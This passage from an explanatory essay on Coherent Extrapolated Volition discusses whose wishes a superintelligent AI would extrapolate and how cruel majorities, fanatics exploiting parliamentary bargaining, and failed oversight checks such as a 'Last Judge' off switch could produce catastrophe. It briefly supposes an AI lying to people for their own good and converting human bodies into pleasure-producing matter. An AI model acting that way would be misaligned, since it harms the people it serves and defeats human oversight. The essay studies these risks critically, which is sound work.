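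His paper gives no weights, but in a passage he had to cut from it, he proposes multiplying the strength of a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. Suppose an ant has a 1% chance of being sentient and, if it is, its interests are a hundredth as strong as a human's. Each ant then counts for one ten-thousandth of a human, and ants as a whole still outweigh humanity by 250 to 1. For the two groups to have equal weight, each ant would have to count for one 2.5-millionth of a human. One could defend a figure that low, but a small disagreement about it would matter more than most disagreements about who belongs in the base.

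The weights matter less if ants and humans want compatible things. CEV looks for agreement rather than just following the larger side. Moret thinks the AI would sacrifice humans only if it couldn't find an outcome that suited both. One critic doubts it could find one, because the resources that support one human could support millions of ants. Moret has conceded that such worries lowered his confidence in SCEV.

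Even in the paper, Moret doesn't conclude that anyone should attempt SCEV. He claims only that there are strong reasons to prefer it if people could carry it out successfully, and he names other reasons that might outweigh them. One is the danger of a near miss. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and fail to detect that they were suffering, whereas an AI that cared less about them would have made fewer. In a worse accident, a reversed sign in the program could make the AI pursue the opposite of what all sentient beings want. Moret also worries about a backlash. If powerful people already favour ordinary CEV, an attempt to replace it with SCEV could leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

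### Would a human-only CEV protect animals anyway?

There is little need to take these risks if humans would come to care enough about animals on reflection. According to Moret, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested in 2019 that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that an AI less short-sighted than people might give it enough weight. Russell also thought it hard to justify building an AI that cares about animals directly, since it would care about them more than humans do. That objection holds only if humans care about animals the right amount.

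One optimist puts the chance that a CEV would be good for non-humans at over 75%. Moret could accept that figure and still reject a human-only base, because it leaves a risk of up to 25% that things go badly, which is more than his argument needs. But he doesn't estimate how likely SCEV is to go badly, so the comparison is incomplete.

The optimists point out that many people already disapprove of how humans treat animals. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 49% of Americans supported a ban on factory farming, though far fewer have stopped buying what those farms produce. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60% of ethicists rated eating meat as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of non-philosophers. This may be partly because people who already care about animals are more likely to become ethicists. Yet ethicists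 ate meat at about the same rate as other philosophers. An extrapolation that made people consistent might change either their diets or their beliefs.

An experiment can rule out that last explanation. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group had an article to read, an optional video and a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Campus restaurant receipts showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

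This is evidence that moral argument can increase concern for animals and change what people buy. But the article about meat argued for vegetarianism, so the experiment shows how students respond to a case for animals, not what they would conclude by reflecting freely. More than half of the meat group still did not agree that factory-farmed meat is unethical. An hour or two of study is also very weak evidence of where centuries of simulated reflection would lead, and the lesson was about farm animals, not insects or digital minds.

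Wild animals may be the hardest case. Tomasik notes that some people want to keep nature free from human interference or spread life through the universe, whatever suffering this involves. He doubts that better information would change all of their minds, because people who have thought hard about abortion still disagree. A commenter on his essay is more hopeful, and expects that people who care about animals' feelings outnumber those who admire the brutality of nature and care more intensely. Tomasik later became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV because he had come to think that a compromise among different values was better than risking getting nothing, though he remained apprehensive about what it might lead to.

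## What if most people's extrapolated wishes are cruel?

Under a human-only CEV, the fate of animals and of any human minority depends on what most people would want if they reflected. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if most people turned out to be selfish even after reflection. He called a very bad result "a real possibility" but refused to block it in advance.

### How much a majority can do

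In CEV, a firm minority can outweigh a lukewarm majority, and blocking an outcome takes less agreement than bringing one about, so it is not a simple majority vote. This difference between blocking and steering is largest for very specific outcomes. Ruling out one particular disaster takes little agreement, but steering everyone into one particular future takes a great deal.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with cheesecake. Suppose the AI extrapolates people so far that their present selves couldn't follow the reasoning, and finds an 80% chance that they will value cheesecake enormously. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

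These rules would give minorities some protection, but Yudkowsky later had second thoughts and decided that a strong enough majority might have to be able to rewrite the whole procedure without compromising with the people it outvoted. He reasoned that a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise. With this change, a minority could block things only until a large enough majority took that power away.

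### The 80% and the 20%

In Yudkowsky's worst case, only 20% of people are nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80% are selfish, so they wouldn't vote for their own misery. But they might vote to let anyone with computing power use it however they like, even to create and torture innocent conscious minds, because this would harm none of the voters and upset only the 20%. The 80% might also rewrite the procedure to exclude the 20%, or make sure the 20% grow up selfish too.

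The original rules might not have prevented this. The 20% want to block torture, but the 80% could say they want to block interference with their computers. If blocking is easier than steering, the outcome depends heavily on which side the programmers treat as blocking.

Yudkowsky argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, add up. That is a good reason to expect that hatred won't prevail, but the torture rule doesn't require hatred. It only requires that most people want to be left alone and don't care what their neighbours do, and those wishes add up too.

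He also points out that anyone who calls humanity rotten is using a standard that came from a human mind. Extrapolation is supposed to follow such standards, including people's wish to be better than they are. He guesses that most people have this wish, but says his evidence for this is worthless.

Michael Dale and Bradford Saad are less hopeful, arguing in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. CEV is meant to improve on people's present preferences, so this record isn't direct evidence against it. But Dale and Saad also discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that make them unreliable. Reflection may not fix this, since people can only judge their values by other values, which natural selection may also have shaped.

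### Should the programmers write in a bill of rights?

Christian Rovner, a correspondent, told Yudkowsky he was uncomfortable with a procedure that didn't rule out cruel outcomes. The obvious remedy is to build into the initial dynamic a list of rights that no majority can remove. Yudkowsky replies that the AI can learn which rights are inalienable only by looking at human minds, and that building in a right most extrapolated people don't recognise gives a minority power over everyone else. He considers this a way of taking over the world, and he wouldn't want al-Qaeda's programmers to do it with their own list. He expects that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

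He guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition would put a bill of rights into whatever system replaced the first one, and might make it permanent.

A natural objection is that a right is supposed to hold whatever anyone thinks of it, so its protection shouldn't depend on a vote. Yudkowsky accepts that people will say this about every right after they adopt it. But in his worst case, they don't adopt the right that would protect the victims, who never had a vote.

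He also gives all mistakes equal weight in his estimate of three mistakes in ten. A mistaken ban on torturing conscious minds would do people very little harm, while leaving it out could be terrible for an enormous number of minds. Other rights are riskier to fix forever. For example, a list written in 1800 might have protected slaveholders' property. This favours a very short list over none, though people would still disagree about what should go on it.

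Rovner said he wanted minorities to have power only over themselves. That amounts to extrapolating each person's wishes separately. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because a shared process can later split up, but separate ones can't merge. If the reverse were true, he would start with separate ones. He admits that if libertarians are right, he is wrong to design anything that allows coercion.

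However, the shared process splits up only if the majority lets it. If the 80% want to control the 20%, the majority won't let them leave, and the 20% will be as stuck as they would be under a badly designed separate process. Separate processes would protect the 20% but not the created minds, because a selfish person could still torture minds in a private world. SCEV would at least add those minds to the base once they existed.

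### Someone with an off switch

Yudkowsky forbids the programmers to steer a running CEV, but he allows them to stop it before it takes irrevocable control. They could give this power to a Last Judge, a person who looks at the result of the extrapolation and answers only yes or no. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off after a "no", so that the programmers learn nothing else about the result.

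The judge has to tell a cruel future from one that is merely shocking. Even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had been shown their country in 2000. Yudkowsky is sure that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. But if nobody looks, a disastrous programming error will go unnoticed. The torture of created minds should be an easy case for the judge. Yudkowsky describes a harder one, in which parents weep because the AI has let their babies develop into something other than human adults, for reasons that wise philosophers endorse.

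Thomas Cederborg, who writes on the forum LessWrong about what goals people should give an AI, thinks such a check could create a false sense of security. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), he points out that the switch could fail, or that reckless people who were sure of their goal could remove it. Even careful people might disable it if it kept stopping the AI and they feared a rival was about to launch something worse. He also considers a version in which the AI extrapolates the judge. An AI that misunderstood what a human mind is might produce something that knew it wasn't quite human and felt it had no right to veto a human project.

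After a "no", the programmers could try another procedure, such as extrapolating an idealised human with a push towards altruism. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), compared with 4 bits for sixteen.

Arbital gives another reason for stopping early. After many attempts, the version that passes may just be the first one whose flaws nobody can see. If every version is bad and each has a 10% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that one gets through is 27% after three attempts (1 − 0.9³) and 81% after sixteen.

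### A vote for the contributors

Yudkowsky later proposed a more elaborate check on Arbital. He supposes that 90% of people would, even after reflection, accept a world where they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The people building and funding the AI belong to the other 10%. He argues that they would then have little reason to give up control. Being fair to the 90% would be unfair to the artificial people, and the 90% weren't supporting the project anyway. The AI would therefore do the following:

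1. It extrapolates everyone alive and works out what they would want it to do.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and asks them for a yes or no. If they say yes, it carries out everyone's CEV.
3. If they say no, it extrapolates everyone again. This time it drops the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare.
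4. It asks the contributors to vote on this fallback. If they say no again, the AI shuts down safely.

The AI has to ignore some strategic thinking, so that people's worries about the check don't affect the first result and contributors don't reject that result just because they hope to like the fallback better. Yudkowsky sees "poetic justice" in the fallback, because people who think it is fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others do the same to them.

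The vote brings back some of the privilege that CEV was meant to remove. This privilege is limited, because the procedure has only three possible outcomes, which gives the contributors at most the same 1.6 bits of influence, and they can't ask for anything for themselves. They could also have prevented the AI from running by never building it. But a rich funder gets a large share of this veto, while a farmer who has never heard of the project gets none.

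The arrangement also fits badly with Yudkowsky's test of asking what he would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do. He would advise them to surround a Last Judge with safeguards, because he doesn't want them to learn that everyone will become an atheist and then interfere. A contributors' vote would let them reject that future. Their extrapolated selves would cast the vote and might be more tolerant, but he would have to rely on their being so.

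It is also unclear how much the vote would help. It protects victims only if the contributors are kinder than most people, as Yudkowsky assumes they are. But if 90% of humanity is selfish at heart, most AI developers and investors may be too.

The fallback also has a problem, because it depends on who counts as "others." Suppose a man cares about every human but doesn't mind hurting artificial people. If "others" means only other humans, the AI keeps his wishes, and the fallback may permit the same cruelty. If it includes artificial people, the AI drops his wishes, but then the programmers have already decided that artificial people matter.

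### Bargaining with people who want to hurt you

Arbital also relies on bargaining to protect minorities, using a model that Bostrom devised for a different problem. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), Bostrom asks how someone should act if they don't know which moral theory is true. He suggests imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord gave the first formal account in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021). In CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of theories.

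The delegates bargain and then vote. While they bargain, they must act as if the result will be decided by a lottery in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

The pretence gives minorities something to trade. A vegan's delegate could give up its influence on many other questions in return for a ban on cruelty to animals. Such trades wouldn't work with the selfish 90%, who Yudkowsky supposes enjoy their power too much to trade it away.

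In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg found that the same pretence gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. The other delegates must bargain as if a fanatic might win the lottery and become dictator. To avoid that risk, they will agree to a milder punishment that is certain.

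Suppose fanatics are 1% of the population, and each would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. The other 99% would create a heaven worth +1, and getting nothing is worth 0. Without a deal, the non-fanatics' expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would therefore accept getting nothing and let the fanatics have the entire future. If the hell is worth −1,000, the expected value is −9.01, and they would accept a future much worse than nothing.

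If fanatics are a fraction q of the population, they can take everything once hell is more than (1 − q)/q times as bad as heaven is good. For one fanatic in a million, the threshold is about a million. Cederborg thinks a powerful AI could always come up with something worse.

Commenters reply that real fanatics are rare, and that people who believe in eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. Cederborg answers that the problem doesn't depend on religious fanatics. A hateful man who would accept extra resources instead of hurting people also gets more of them the more he wants to hurt people. Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates, but he had no full definition of it, according to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, which reprints his proposal. A ban wouldn't help much here anyway, because the fanatics aren't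 bluffing.

In 2023 Yudkowsky agreed on Arbital that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator, a proposal that had been on the site since 2016. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The 2004 rules would easily handle these fanatics, since nearly everyone would strongly oppose them. But those rules are weak against a large majority, which is the case bargaining was meant to help with.

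Cederborg instead proposes that the AI consider a wish about a person, Steve, only if the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish Steve. But it may be hard to say which wishes are about Steve, and the rule protects only people in the extrapolation base. It would not protect the minds that the selfish 80% create and torture unless the AI included those minds in the base.

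### Relying less on what people want

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses two ways to make the choice of base less important. One is his "moral rightness" proposal, in which the AI works out what is morally right and does it. This proposal needs no extrapolation base, so a cruel majority has no influence. But the morally right action might be one that hardly anyone wants. If it is right to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert all the matter it can reach, including people's bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure.

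His "moral permissibility" proposal is less drastic. The AI picks whichever morally permissible action humanity's CEV would prefer, and shuts down if the instruction turns out to make no sense, for instance because there are no moral facts. This would stop the 80% from allowing torture, provided torture really is impermissible, and still leave people free to choose among acceptable futures. One drawback is that the AI may shut down without doing anything. Another is that when several very different futures are permissible, the outcome still depends on whose wishes are extrapolated.

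Both proposals assume that "right" and "permissible" mean the same thing no matter who uses them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends a theory in which a person who calls something right refers to what their own extrapolated volition would endorse. If he is correct, an AI told to do what is right may extrapolate the volition of whoever gave the instruction, and we would again have to decide whose volition counts.

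More recently, Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, proposed limits that even extrapolated wishes may not override. They argue that AI should be competent within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and object that CEV has no standard of correctness except what people would want. If idealised humans approved of lying to people for their own good, an AI following CEV would lie to them, while an AI with a fixed honesty constraint would not. Their evidence that common values can be harmful includes a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. This is evidence about how parents behave now, but only weak evidence about what they would want after reflection.

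Kazeev and Phan accept that their constraints come from a particular tradition. They defend the constraints by arguing that each can be tested without relying on popular opinion. For example, one can check a claim against the facts, or check whether officials apply a law predictably. But a mistaken constraint would bind people even if everyone came to see it as a mistake.

These constraints would also do little to protect the victims in Yudkowsky's worst case. If the 80% made torturing created minds legal, an AI could help them do it while staying honest, accurate and within the law. Kazeev and Phan would keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but their constraints don't determine what those limits should be. A ban on torturing conscious minds would cover this case, but someone would have to tell the AI which minds are conscious, and any mind they wrongly left out would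 have no protection.
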